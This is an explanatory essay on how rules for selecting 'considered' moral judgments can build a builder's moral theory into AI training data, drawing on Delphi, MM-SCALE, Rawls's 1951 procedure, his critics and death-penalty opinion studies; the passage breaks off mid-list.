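# Circularity in deciding which moral judgments count as considered when building AI training data

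## What considered judgments are and where circularity can enter

Some AI systems learn about morality from examples. Their builders show people short descriptions of conduct, ask whether each act is right or wrong, and train a model to give the same answers. Builders often keep only the answers they count as considered judgments, which are moral judgments people make under conditions that seem to favour getting them right, such as knowing the facts, being calm and having nothing to gain from the verdict. Critics object that a rule for telling considered judgments from the rest can introduce the builder's own moral theory into the data. The trained model will then tend to agree with that theory, and its agreement will be weak evidence that the theory is correct.

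The American political philosopher John Rawls was already guarding against this circularity in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which set out whose judgments, made under what conditions, may count as evidence for moral principles.

### From verdicts to a trained model

A moral label is a recorded human verdict on a case, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", that builders use to train or test an AI system. To collect labels for *MM-SCALE*, for example, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) hired crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker saw a picture of a social situation with three to five actions someone might take in it, and rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable). Each action's label is the mean of three workers' ratings. The 21,977 actions form a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for testing models.

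Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, pooled 1.7 million labels from existing datasets and used about 1.4 million of them to train Delphi, a model that takes a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and returns a verdict such as "it's bad". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its verdicts closer to the recorded ones. The training target is the pattern of verdicts that builders train a system to reproduce. Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels that the researchers had kept back for testing.

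A filter between the worker and the model is any rule or check that decides which judges or labels enter the dataset. Park and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks, had an approval rate above 95%, and passed a qualifying task on how to use the rating scale. Delphi's builders kept the labels of their source datasets unchanged, but those sources had their own rules. One of them, ETHICS, left out scenarios likely to divide people, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so it supplied no labels on those cases.

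Builders have good reasons to filter labels. Workers paid by the task may click without reading, and others may misunderstand the case and so judge a different one. If such errors are random, collecting more answers per case reduces the damage. Shared prejudice is harder to deal with, because adding more people with the same bias only makes the biased answer look more secure. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the Delphi work, concedes that a model built on crowdsourced morality is open to the "systemic, shared prejudices" of the crowdworkers, who in this case were mostly educated, white and American. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that human preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, so alignment needs some procedure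 for evaluating them. Filtering is about the crudest such procedure, because it acts before training starts and can only keep or discard each label.

### What makes a judgment considered

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgment in Rawls's later sense comes from someone who has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Such a person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, lists haste, duress, self-interest, coercion and cognitive error as grounds for excluding a judgment.

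Considered judgments are the usual starting material for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular judgments, general principles and background beliefs to one another until they fit. The ideal observer, a related but more demanding notion, is an imagined judge who is fully informed, rational and impartial, and whose reactions philosophers take to indicate what is right. No crowdworker meets that standard, but a builder of training data who selects workers for knowledge, calm and impartiality is looking for those who come closest to it.

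The definition of a considered judgment concerns how the judgment came about and places no limit on its content, so a person can satisfy every condition and still, as the Stanford entry notes, be grossly mistaken. Dataset builders also can't observe most of these conditions directly, since a spreadsheet of ratings doesn't show whether the raters were calm or acting in good faith. Builders therefore use proxies such as approval rates, quiz scores or agreement with other workers, which may select for something other than the intended conditions.

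### Three problems under one name

"Circular" covers three different complaints about a filter, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Verdict circularity is choosing judges or labels because of the verdicts they give, then citing the result as support for those verdicts. For example, a builder discards every worker who accepts white lies, trains a model on the remaining workers' judgments, and claims that human moral judgment condemns white lies. Both steps are needed for circularity. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a check that depends on verdicts. A test item passes only if, among other conditions, at least two thirds of the annotators pick the option that the researchers intended as the better one. This is harmless as a way to confirm that readers understand an item as its writers meant it, but it would become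 circular if someone cited the surviving items as evidence that the intended options really are better.

Theory dependence occurs when a filter relies on a disputed moral premise without naming any verdict. For example, a builder who believes that morality is impartial drops every judge with a personal stake in the case, including a mother who thinks she owes her own child more than she owes a stranger's. Moral aims can also guide what a builder adds. Jiang and colleagues added a corpus about racist and sexist speech to Delphi's training data to reduce unjust bias, and they acknowledge in their 2021 preprint that goals of equity can guide the choice of examples. Reducing unjust bias is a moral goal, even if few readers will object to it. Keeping every answer and counting them all equally also relies on a premise, that every answer deserves equal weight. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why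 we need biased AI*, argue that neutrality can itself be a contestable value. Some theory dependence is probably unavoidable, so it is useful to ask which premise a given filter needs and who disputes it.

The regress of criteria arises because whoever sets or certifies the criteria must meet further criteria. If a builder appoints a panel of ethicists to decide which workers are competent, a critic can ask who decided that the panel was competent. Every attempt at justification faces a version of this problem, since the chain of supporting beliefs never ends unless some beliefs need no support or beliefs can support one another. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) applies the point to considered judgments, arguing that the conditions for admitting a judgment also need justifying and that the justification should not presuppose those same conditions.

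### What a filter does to the numbers

The effect of a filter on the mix of verdicts follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of the judgments on a case give some verdict. The filter passes a fraction *a* of those and a fraction *b* of all the others. The surviving judgments then stand in the proportion *p* × *a* to (1 − *p*) × *b*. In terms of odds (the number of judgments that give the verdict, divided by the number that do not):

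odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (pass rate of those who give the verdict ÷ pass rate of those who do not)

Here it is with invented numbers, for 100 judgments of a single act.

| Verdict | Judgments collected | Pass rate | Judgments kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" | 60 | 50% | 30 | 60% | 45% |
| "Wrong" | 40 | 90% | 36 | 40% | 55% |

The odds of "permissible" start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio of the pass rates is 50 to 90, or about 0.56. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.83, or 30 to 36, so most of the remaining judgments are against "permissible". If the builder settles each case by majority vote, the training target for this case flips, and the model is trained without any record that most of the people asked had said the opposite.

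Only the ratio of the pass rates affects the shares. A filter that kept 5% and 9% would discard far more data than the one in the table but produce the same shares, while one that dropped half of each kind of judgment would change only the size of the dataset. Reporting how many labels a filter removed therefore doesn't show how far it moved the answer. Mild filters that favor the same verdict also compound. Three in a row that each pass 80% of the "permissible" judgments and all of the "wrong" ones multiply the odds of "permissible" by about 0.51, a slightly larger shift than the single filter in the table produces.

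### Why the shift alone proves nothing

This arithmetic is not circular. Suppose a pharmacist sells cough syrup for a baby, and the leaflet in the box warns that the syrup is dangerous to infants. The filter is one factual question about the leaflet. Workers who didn't read the leaflet tend to answer "permissible" because they see an ordinary sale, while those who read it tend to answer "wrong". The filter removes more of the workers who skipped the leaflet, so the share of "permissible" answers falls from 60% to 45%. The data have improved because knowledge led people to the right verdict.

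A different filter could remove workers who agree, on a questionnaire, that a seller owes a buyer nothing beyond the terms of the sale. If the pass rates were still 50% and 90%, the table would be the same, but many people would now call the result rigged. Anyone who sees only the shares before and after filtering can't tell which filter was used.

Reading the shift as a correction rather than a distortion assumes that the people who pass are better judges of this question than the people who fail. Part of that assumption is factual. The workers who read leaflets may also differ from the others in age or schooling, and that may explain the difference in verdicts. The other part is often moral. Even the leaflet question assumes that danger to a baby bears on whether the sale is permissible. The question seems neutral because hardly anyone disputes this. Other assumptions are much less secure.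 For the sale of a kidney, for example, two filters that each look sensible can favour opposite verdicts.

Someone who filters answers to arithmetic problems can check the filter against an independent answer key, but moral questions have no agreed key. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. In their view, existing attempts implicitly assume moral realism, the position that there are objective moral facts, and so beg the question of how ethical a system's outputs are. The problem with filters arises whether or not they are right about realism, because even a convinced realist has to identify the correct moral answers without relying on the filter being checked.

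### When the circularity matters

Whether any of this counts against a dataset depends on what its builder goes on to claim for the model.

One possible claim is that the model predicts the retained labels. Circularity does not undermine this claim, because the test labels came through the same selection as the training labels. Delphi's 92.8% measures how well the model matches those labels, whatever one thinks of the workers. Jiang and colleagues release their labels without endorsing them as correct. Park and colleagues likewise treat a model's disagreement with their benchmark as a departure from their annotators' consensus, not as proof that the model is morally wrong.

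A claim about what people in general think is riskier because it is open to the kind of sampling error that pollsters routinely deal with. In the invented example, a model trained on the 66 surviving judgments would classify the act as wrong, even though 60 of the 100 people had called it permissible.

Circularity mainly threatens the claim that the trained model independently supports a moral view, and how much it does so depends on which of the three problems is present. Evidence supports a view only if it was more likely to appear if the view is true than if it is false. Under strict verdict circularity, the unwelcome verdict has a pass rate of zero, so it never survives filtering, however many people gave it. The outcome is certain in advance and supports nothing. Theory dependence is less destructive. With pass rates of 50% for "permissible" and 90% for the opposing verdict, "permissible"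 would have kept its majority after filtering if more than about 64% of people had given it at the start, so people's answers still affected the result. But only readers who accept the premise behind the unequal pass rates have been given a reason to take that result as support. The regress may leave the support intact and only prevent anyone from showing that it exists.

Builders do not always keep these claims separate. The Delphi preprint states that its aim is purely descriptive and that prescriptive conclusions would require further arguments. It also suggests that, if objective moral truths exist, the method may converge on them "through the refinement and filtering of moral commonsense". That convergence would depend on the filter, and would count as a discovery only if the filter favoured true verdicts for reasons that did not already assume them. Fabi and Hagendorff avoid this risk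 because they want builders to select training data for ethically desirable traits, openly and deliberately. A model that then displays those traits is working as designed, and nobody has offered its behaviour as evidence of what is morally true.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi preprint, argues that a model that issues moral judgments cannot be purely descriptive. Moral judgments prescribe how things ought to be, so the model creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intended. This is persuasive as an account of how people will use such a model. Someone who asks a question and reads "it's wrong" is not given the more accurate answer, that most of a selected group of workers would have called it wrong. The argument does not make the prediction evidence of what is wrong, but users can treat it as evidence, and so complete the circle, even when the builders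 have not claimed that it is.

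## Defining competent judges without naming their verdicts

A builder who wants a model's verdicts to count as evidence has to choose the judges by something other than their answers. Rawls faced the same problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He modeled his search for a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests on inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a theory. Inductive logicians try to state rules that fit the judgments sensible people already make about what is credible, and Rawls wanted to state principles that fit the judgments sensible people already make about what is just. He called a set of such principles an explication if any competent person who applied it intelligently and consistently would reach the same verdicts, case by case, as the original judges had reached without it.

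For Rawls, the only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to produce considered judgments of competent judges that it contradicts or fails to cover. Who qualifies as a judge therefore matters a great deal, because someone who doesn't qualify can't supply a counterexample.

*The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013) traces the scheme to Rawls's 1950 doctoral dissertation and interprets it as a reply to the positivists, who modelled all knowledge on science and thought moral reasoning futile. Rawls's scheme uses the judgments of reasonable people the way science uses observations, so other investigators must be able to check where those judgments came from.

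### Who may judge

A competent judge, for Rawls, has four characteristics.

1. **Intelligence.** Rawls means roughly what intelligence tests measure, and he sets the bar at normal, on the assumption that ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant ones.
2. **Knowledge.** The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world and about the usual consequences of common actions, and also knows the particular facts of the case.
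3. **Reasonableness.** The judge is willing to let the criteria of inductive logic settle what to believe, looks for reasons on both sides, stays open to changing an opinion, and tries to allow for personal prejudices.
4. **Sympathetic knowledge of human interests.** The judge knows some interests from experience and can imagine the rest, doesn't treat personal preferences as the measure of what other people's interests are worth, and gives each interest in the conflict the care it would get if it were the judge's own.

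Rawls admits that these tests are vague and that many people would be borderline cases. He counts as competent judges only those who pass beyond reasonable doubt. He says we already know what such people are like, because we would want them to decide a case in which our own interests were at stake.

### Which of their judgments count

Even a competent judge can have a bad day, so Rawls adds seven conditions on the judgment itself.

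| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | Fear obstructs justice |
| The judge gains nothing immediate and personal from the decision | Partiality obstructs it too |
| The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably not very difficult and of a kind that comes up in ordinary life | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
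| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision |
| The judge feels certain of the verdict | Verdicts that seem right to the people who give them repay study better than confused ones |
| Competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases the same way | A verdict on which competent people disagree deserves no confidence |
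| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Otherwise the test of those principles would be circular |

### The two safeguards

Rawls set two rules to avoid circularity. One, on the choice of judges, is that competence may not be defined by a person's verdicts or principles, "at least at the beginning of our inquiry". He wants to use the fact that competent judges seem to apply a principle intuitively as one ground for accepting it. If he had defined a competent judge as someone who puts liberty before wealth, finding that competent judges do so would have given him no reason to accept that principle.

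Under the other rule, the last condition in the table, Rawls wants people to reach their verdicts without using the principle being tested. If a convinced utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, decides twenty cases by adding up the happiness at stake, the principle of utility will fit all twenty verdicts, but the fit will show only that the sums were right. People may still think for as long as they like, and they may even use a common-sense rule such as "promises ought to be kept".

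This second rule has a drawback that Rawls doesn't discuss. It allows a judge to decide by recalling that people should keep their promises but not by calculating happiness, although both involve applying a moral rule. The remaining judgments will therefore be biased towards whatever people believe before they take up a theory. The rule also depends on introspection. Someone who grew up with a principle may apply it without noticing, and those verdicts will then count as independent support for it.

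A definition of competent judges could avoid circularity and still be arbitrary, so Rawls also defends his choice of traits. He argues that they are the ones experience associates with coming to know things. Intelligence, information and an open mind help in any inquiry, and people everywhere can have them to some degree. He contrasts this approach with ideologies, which claim a monopoly of truth and justice for some race, class or institution and define competence by features with no known connection to gaining knowledge.

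Dataset builders could test a criterion for choosing judges by asking whether it would help someone get the right answer in a field where nobody's morals were in dispute. MM-SCALE's requirement that crowdworkers have a record of approved work does fairly well, because such a record is a rough sign of care. The criterion of residence in the United States or the United Kingdom needs some further justification, such as command of English.

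Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila conclude from the rule about judges that Rawls has a non-circular evidence base, because one can assess a judge's traits without looking at the judge's verdicts. The rule does avoid verdict circularity, at least in the choice of judges, but several of the traits and conditions are not free of moral theory.

### Weighing each interest as one's own

Rawls defends the traits of a competent judge as ones people need in order to come to know things. This defence supports sympathy less well than the other traits. For intelligence and knowledge, he can point to success in other inquiries. For sympathy, he says only that people believe sympathetic habits are necessary for making fair decisions on moral issues. Nobody can confirm that belief from past decisions without first knowing which ones were fair.

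The belief that a judge must work out what would seem just if every interest in the case were as much the judge's own as it is someone else's also has moral content. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) shows how a similar idea can lead to classical utilitarianism. Rawls considers an ideal observer who is also perfectly sympathetic and takes the place of each affected person in turn. Imagined pains cancel imagined pleasures, and the strength of the observer's approval matches the net total. Rawls thinks utilitarianism is mistaken because it merges many people's desires into a single system, as if one person had them all.

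In a hypothetical case, a new road would save 500 commuters a little time, worth 1 unit of satisfaction each, but take one family's home, a loss of 100 units. A judge who imagines living all these lives and adds up the result finds a net gain of 400 and approves the road. A judge who thinks of them as separate lives may deny that 500 small conveniences can make up for the family's loss, since none of them reaches the family.

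In the 1951 paper, Rawls asks judges to picture all the interests and then follow their sense of justice, not to add the interests up. He later describes another way to picture them, in which someone expects to split into all the members of a society and live each life separately. That person would no longer find the principle of utility the natural choice. So the sympathy test doesn't make every competent judge a utilitarian, but it tends to favor moral views on which everyone's interests start out equal over those on which rank or kinship gives some people a greater claim from the start.

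Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, presses the point with the example of Athens under Pericles, in the fifth century BC, where people of good sense accepted and even required class distinctions. If Rawls dismisses those Athenians because their outlook repels us, he breaks his own rule by choosing judges for their verdicts. A better reply is that an Athenian slaveholder who never gave a slave's interests the care he gave his own fails the sympathy test. This excludes him because of a trait, so it respects the rule against naming verdicts. But the slaveholder could fairly answer that his opponents have built their conclusion about slaves into the entry requirements, as a premise about whose interests deserve that care. This is theory dependence, and the premise isn't neutral just because nearly everyone now accepts it.

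Alican grants that Rawls could disqualify particular opponents in this piecemeal way, but denies that he could disqualify all of them. Some economists and lawmakers favour a welfare state, and others favour free markets with little interference. Neither preference is a sign of low intelligence, ignorance or lack of sympathy.

Requiring competent judges to reason inductively also introduces a premise. Rawls illustrates his principles with the Inquisition, which justified itself on the ground that heretics increase the number of the damned. One of his principles allows an institution to override a person's claim only where evidence, by inductive standards, supports the expectation of harm to others. There is no such evidence about damnation, so the Inquisition was unjust. But a competent judge must already be willing to let inductive standards settle what to believe, and someone who accepted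 the danger of damnation on the Church's authority would probably not have qualified. The standard is a good one, but because it appears in both the test for judges and the principle their judgments are supposed to support, some of the agreement between the judges and the principle is built in.

### Certainty, agreement and real cases

Requiring judges to feel certain can shift the balance of verdicts, even though the requirement concerns only their state of mind, because certainty may not be spread evenly over the two sides of a question. A person who sees strong claims on both sides may choose one with some doubt, while a person who sees only one claim feels sure. If 90% of those who call an act wrong feel certain, but only half of those who call it permissible do, the certainty test has the same pass rates that reversed the majority in the earlier invented example. *The Method of Reflective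 Equilibrium* argues for dropping the requirement because many weaker convictions might together outweigh one firm one, and a person who excludes them in advance never gets to weigh them. The person is most likely to drop the least confident judgments later anyway, after comparing them with everything else.

The requirement that competent judges agree conflicts somewhat with Rawls's own safeguard. The requirement doesn't specify a verdict, and it would keep the opposite verdict if most competent judges had given that one. But applying it requires looking at what the judges said and discarding the judgments that don't match. The remaining judgments are unanimous because of this filter, so their unanimity is not a sign of their truth. The requirement also works against moral pioneers, because when the first competent people condemn a practice that everyone accepts, their judgment doesn't count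 as considered until enough others join them.

The agreement condition can also remove the evidence needed to decide between two theories. Suppose both have competent supporters, and the theories agree on 80 kinds of case and differ on 20. If the supporters' intuitions match the theory they favor, judges will split on those 20, and the agreement condition will remove them. Both theories fit the remaining 80 perfectly, so the choice between them may depend on Rawls's other demand on an explication, that it be as simple and elegant as possible.

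Rawls lets hard cases back in at a later stage. He counts it in a principle's favor if it can settle a disputed question, such as the justification of punishment, to the satisfaction of all or nearly all competent judges after open discussion. That helps when discussion produces agreement, but otherwise Alican's dilemma remains. A consensus wide enough to include nearly every competent judge will be too thin to support any useful principle, and a richer one will beg the question. His example of a judgment that would pass is that parents must not hire assassins to get their children out of the house, but judgments about abortion, which people need help with, would not. He considers the objection that Rawls needs agreement only on basic judgments such as "murder is wrong", and answers that people who accept this judgment still draw opposite conclusions from it.

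Alican may overstate how thin the shared core is. Agreement that torture and punishing the innocent are wrong is not trivial, and it counts against some theories. But he is right that agreement gets scarcer as the questions get harder, so a procedure that admits only agreed judgments helps least with the hard questions, which are the ones people most want guidance on.

Rawls excludes hypothetical cases, which favours moral views that handle familiar cases well. Critics of utilitarianism often rely on invented cases, such as a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one and sharing out the organs. If only actual conflicts count, preferably easy and common ones, these critics lose most of their evidence. Rawls's reason is respectable, since people are likely to judge better where they have had practice. He goes further when choosing his own illustration, recommending decisions that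 are already the well-established result of discussion among moralists, jurists and others who have thought about the question.

Rawls requires a considered judgment to settle an actual dispute, but anyone who adapts his method to training data, as Delphi's builders did, soon drops this condition. The workers who rated actions for MM-SCALE were considering what someone might do in a pictured scene and had no dispute to settle, so none of their ratings is a considered judgment on Rawls's terms. Rawls never applied his conditions either. He lists no judges and collects no verdicts, and Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila point out that his examples justify principles he already had and omit the step from judgments to principles.

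### How Rawls loosened the conditions

*A Theory of Justice* drops most of these conditions. As Rechnitzer and Schmidt observe, Rawls no longer explicitly requires a competent judge. He also omits the demand for agreement across times and places, the ban on hypothetical cases and the rule against consciously applying principles. He keeps only the short list described earlier, which includes calm and the absence of a personal stake, and a rule that lets us set aside hesitant judgments. He still insists that the criteria are not arbitrary, because they resemble those for considered judgments on any subject.

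The shorter list brings in less moral theory. Judges no longer have to give other people's interests the same weight as their own, and a lone dissenter's judgment is as admissible as anyone else's. The list still includes felt confidence, which biases the selection as it did before.

In exchange, Rawls gave up some of the protection in his 1951 paper. That paper drew on many judges and many cases, in the hope that individual biases would cancel out. In the later book Rawls counts only his own views and the reader's, and uses other people's opinions only to clarify his own thinking. He also expects a person who meets an attractive theory of justice to revise some earlier judgments to suit it. A theory should then match the judgments that remain after this reflection, in what he calls reflective equilibrium. The 1951 paper had already allowed a principle that passed the other tests to overturn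 a stray judgment. For example, people who blame someone for a trait he could not have changed might reconsider when they hear a principle that forbids such blame. In the later method such revision is normal, so some of the fit between principles and judgments comes from adjusting the judgments. A good fit is therefore no longer the kind of test that the rule against applying principles was meant to protect.

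### Hare, Singer and Brandt

R. M. Hare, then perhaps the most influential moral philosopher in the English-speaking world, reviewed the book in 1973. Kuklick (2022), in *John Rawls and R. M. Hare*, describes the review as hostile throughout and so long that the editor had to split it over two issues. Hare had his own reasons to distrust shared moral feeling. He had spent more than three years as a prisoner of the Japanese, and later wrote that examples of cultural diversity had made him stop believing in a universal moral standard known by intuition.

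Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* presents Hare's case against Rawls alongside those of Peter Singer and Richard Brandt. Hare objected that Rawls checks his theory against opinions that he and his readers happen to share, a "cosy unanimity", and mistakes the match for truth. Hare thought people's actual moral judgments could test an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do, but not a principle about what they ought to do. In his view, agreement on facts, logic and the interests of the parties may come before the argument, but agreement on substantial moral questions should result from it.

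Singer asked why anyone should treat intuitive judgments as fixed points when they may descend from "discarded religious systems" or from customs that once helped a group survive. He added that if a theory is valid only relative to the judgments it starts from, two societies with different judgments could have different theories that are both valid. Brandt argued that firm conviction gives a moral belief no more standing than a fiction, and that making such beliefs cohere may only reshuffle prejudices. He wanted people to step outside their tradition and ask which parts of it they could still justify.

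All three worry about where the verdicts come from. This objection applies to Rawls's 1951 scheme as well, and it doesn't require accusing him of picking judges by their verdicts. A calm, informed and sympathetic person with nothing to gain may still have absorbed a prejudice in childhood and now feel certain of it. If competent people in many places absorbed the same prejudice, it will satisfy the agreement condition.

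O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defended Rawls against Hare and Singer. He argued that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges agree on, not on intuitions as such. He also argued that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that every such procedure must appeal to some moral consensus at some point.

That last claim is hard to avoid, so Hare needs to show how agreement on facts, logic and interests alone could yield a moral conclusion. The rest of the reply fits the 1951 paper better than it fits the book Hare and Singer were criticising, in which Rawls no longer asked for competent judges and consulted only himself and the reader. It also shares the problem with relying on agreement, since a consensus among people selected for their traits can be no more neutral than those traits.

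O'Neil thought it unlikely that competent judges in different societies would agree on nothing. If they did, he was willing to accept that conflicting sets of judgments might be equally valid for different societies. A builder who adopts his defence therefore can't present a model trained on one society's judges as evidence against another's morality.

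## Excluding judgments as uninformed, biased or interested

Rawls's tests of competence apply to people, but dataset builders more often test single judgments, discarding one if the person who gave it lacked the facts, was biased or stood to gain. None of these grounds refers to the verdict itself, but the builder still has to decide which facts a judge must know, which influences are improper and which interests count as a stake. People who disagree about a moral question often disagree about these too.

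### Which facts an informed judge must know

In 1972, in *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and conjectured that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, and that if they were fully informed they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Gallup found 50% in favor later that year, but Marshall had already dismissed such polls as the opinions of people who didn't know what they were approving. *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion* (Kennedy-Kollar, 2008) explains that the Court had tied the ban on cruel and unusual punishment to society's evolving standards of decency, so Marshall could argue that a penalty was unconstitutional if informed people would abhor it.

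Marshall in effect proposed counting only the judgments of people who know the facts about the death penalty, and he predicted that most of them would condemn it. He doubted that information would change the minds of people who support it as retribution, because they think murderers deserve to die whatever good or harm comes of it. He expected these people to be few. He also denied that retribution alone could justify the penalty, as *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) points out. That denial excludes a moral reason, regardless of how much the people who hold it know.

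Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test. They asked 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, what they knew and thought about the death penalty, gave each an essay to read, and then asked again. By Clarke and colleagues' account, the essay had four versions. One disputed the claim that executions deter murder. Another described the psychological effects of years on death row, racial and economic discrimination, and botched executions. A third combined the two, and the fourth, for comparison, was on an unrelated topic. The experiment took an hour. Support for the death penalty fell, but not far enough to leave a majority opposed.

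Reviewers disagree about how much support for the death penalty fell in the Amherst study. Clarke and colleagues call the drop substantial, and Kennedy-Kollar calls it statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes* (Cox, 2010) reports that the drop was not significant. Cox notes that Marshall cited the study in support of his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, when the Court upheld a new set of death penalty laws in 1976. By then 35 states had passed such laws, largely because voters wanted them. Marshall granted that this showed what Americans found acceptable, but he still argued that they would reject the death penalty if they knew more.

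Some later researchers again used short texts or a single lecture, while others had people study the subject for weeks. These researchers include Kennedy-Kollar and Cox, Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), Bohm, Clark and Aveni (*Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, 1991), Wright, Bohm and Jamieson (1995), and Lambert and Clarke (2001).

| Test | People | Information | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
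| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer | 39 Canadian undergraduates | A 3,500-word essay, library reading and discussion over two weeks | 71% of the informed group ended up opposed, 24% in favor |
| Bohm and colleagues | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of them in the course | Two hours every weekday for four weeks | Modest fall in support; most still in favor |
| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson | 106 students, 38 of them in the course | A college course | Slight fall in support |
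| Lambert and Clarke | 730 students in Michigan | A short essay | Significant fall only after an essay on executing innocent people |
| Kennedy-Kollar | 187 students in New York | A lecture either for or against the death penalty | Opponents became less opposed after either lecture; supporters did not change |
| Cox | 362 students in the northeastern US | Short texts on one of five topics, or on all five | Significant change only after texts on cost or economic discrimination |

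The Canadian result supports Marshall most strongly, but it comes from only 21 students. Kennedy-Kollar reports that 47.6% of them supported the death penalty beforehand and 19.1% were undecided, and suspects that the undecided students accounted for much of the shift. If the percentages all describe the same 21 students, the group began with 10 supporters, 4 undecided and 7 opponents, and ended with 5, 1 and 15. Even if every original opponent stayed opposed and all four undecided students joined them, that makes only 11 opponents, so at least four of the final 15 must have started as supporters. Four students can't tell us much about the American public.

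Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, take Marshall's conjecture as a model for correcting the moral judgments that an AI system learns from. They write that it "has been confirmed", citing only the Amherst study, but this overstates the evidence. Most later tests found that informed people became somewhat less favorable to the death penalty without turning against it, and Kennedy-Kollar found a shift in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, a later study of 122 students, reports only qualified support. Marshall's exception for retribution has better support than his general claim. Bohm and colleagues found that knowledge had little effect on opinion to the extent that the opinion was based on retribution, and a follow-up, *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, strongly supported the same conclusion.

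All these experiments depend on someone's choice of what to tell people. Kennedy-Kollar describes the Amherst essays as decidedly abolitionist, with no arguments from the other side. Cox adds that they seem to have left out two matters Marshall had stressed, the risk of executing an innocent person and the cost of the death penalty compared with life imprisonment. A supporter of the death penalty could instead provide a full account of what the murderers did and what their victims' families went through, and could say just as fairly that anyone who hasn't read it is uninformed. Who presents the facts may also matter. In several of the college courses, the instructor announced his opposition to the death penalty at the start, and Cox points out that students may have gone along with him in the hope of a better grade.

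In Kennedy-Kollar's experiment, students who opposed the death penalty became less opposed even after a lecture made up entirely of arguments against it. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its antithesis* (2010), the journal article on the experiment, also faults earlier work for presuming that there is an objective set of facts about the death penalty to present. The result calls for some caution, because every student heard one of the two lectures, so nobody knows how far opinion would have shifted without one, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Still, people building training data can't assume that a one-sided briefing will move opinion toward its own side, or that adding an equal amount of material from the other side will cancel its effect.

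It is also unclear which facts change minds. An essay about innocent people changed the views of Lambert and Clarke's students, but an essay on deterrence did not. Cox found no significant change among students who read about wrongful convictions or among those who read about all five topics. When Cox compared the topics directly, the differences between them were too small to rule out chance.

The choice of facts also reflects a view about what could make an execution right or wrong. Figures on deterrence matter to someone who thinks punishment has to prevent crime, but hardly matter to a retributivist. When Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in northern California, most said they would keep their opinion of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. If a builder drops everyone who fails a quiz on deterrence, some retributivists will be excluded for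 not knowing facts that their views don't depend on.

Clarke and colleagues found a better candidate in evidence that courts condemn innocent people. Retributivists want guilty people to get what they deserve, so this evidence bears on their case for the death penalty as much as on anyone else's. In a small pilot study, most participants supported the death penalty less strongly after reading about wrongful convictions, although few changed their position dramatically. The least partisan requirement is knowledge of facts that every side already treats as relevant, but there will be few such facts, and knowing them will fall well short of being fully informed.

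"Fully informed" is a dangerous standard because it has no upper limit. Cox argues that the readers of a short essay don't meet it, and suggests that more information might have reduced support further. That may be true, but anyone can say the same after any disappointing result. Most of the Alabama students still favored the death penalty after forty hours of classes, and an abolitionist could reply that they needed eighty. A builder who keeps extending the reading list until the judges condemn the penalty is using the verdict to decide how much information is enough. Fixing the list and the pass mark before anyone sees the verdicts prevents this, though the list can still be partisan.

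### What makes an influence a bias

When we call an influence on a judgment a bias, we are saying that it should not have affected the judgment. A doctor who gives kidneys to tall patients is biased, because height shouldn't matter, while a doctor who gives them to the most urgent cases is not. The two doctors' psychology may differ only in which feature of the patient they noticed.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to avoid deciding for themselves which influences are improper. They want an AI system to stand in for an ideal observer by predicting how people would distribute scarce kidneys if they were informed, rational and impartial.

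1. **Gather features.** Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. **Edit them.** They merge answers that mean the same thing, clarify vague ones, and add features that ethicists have proposed and respondents may not have thought of.
3. **Test them.** New respondents say whether the features on the edited list are relevant and whether anything is missing. The result is three lists, of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features.
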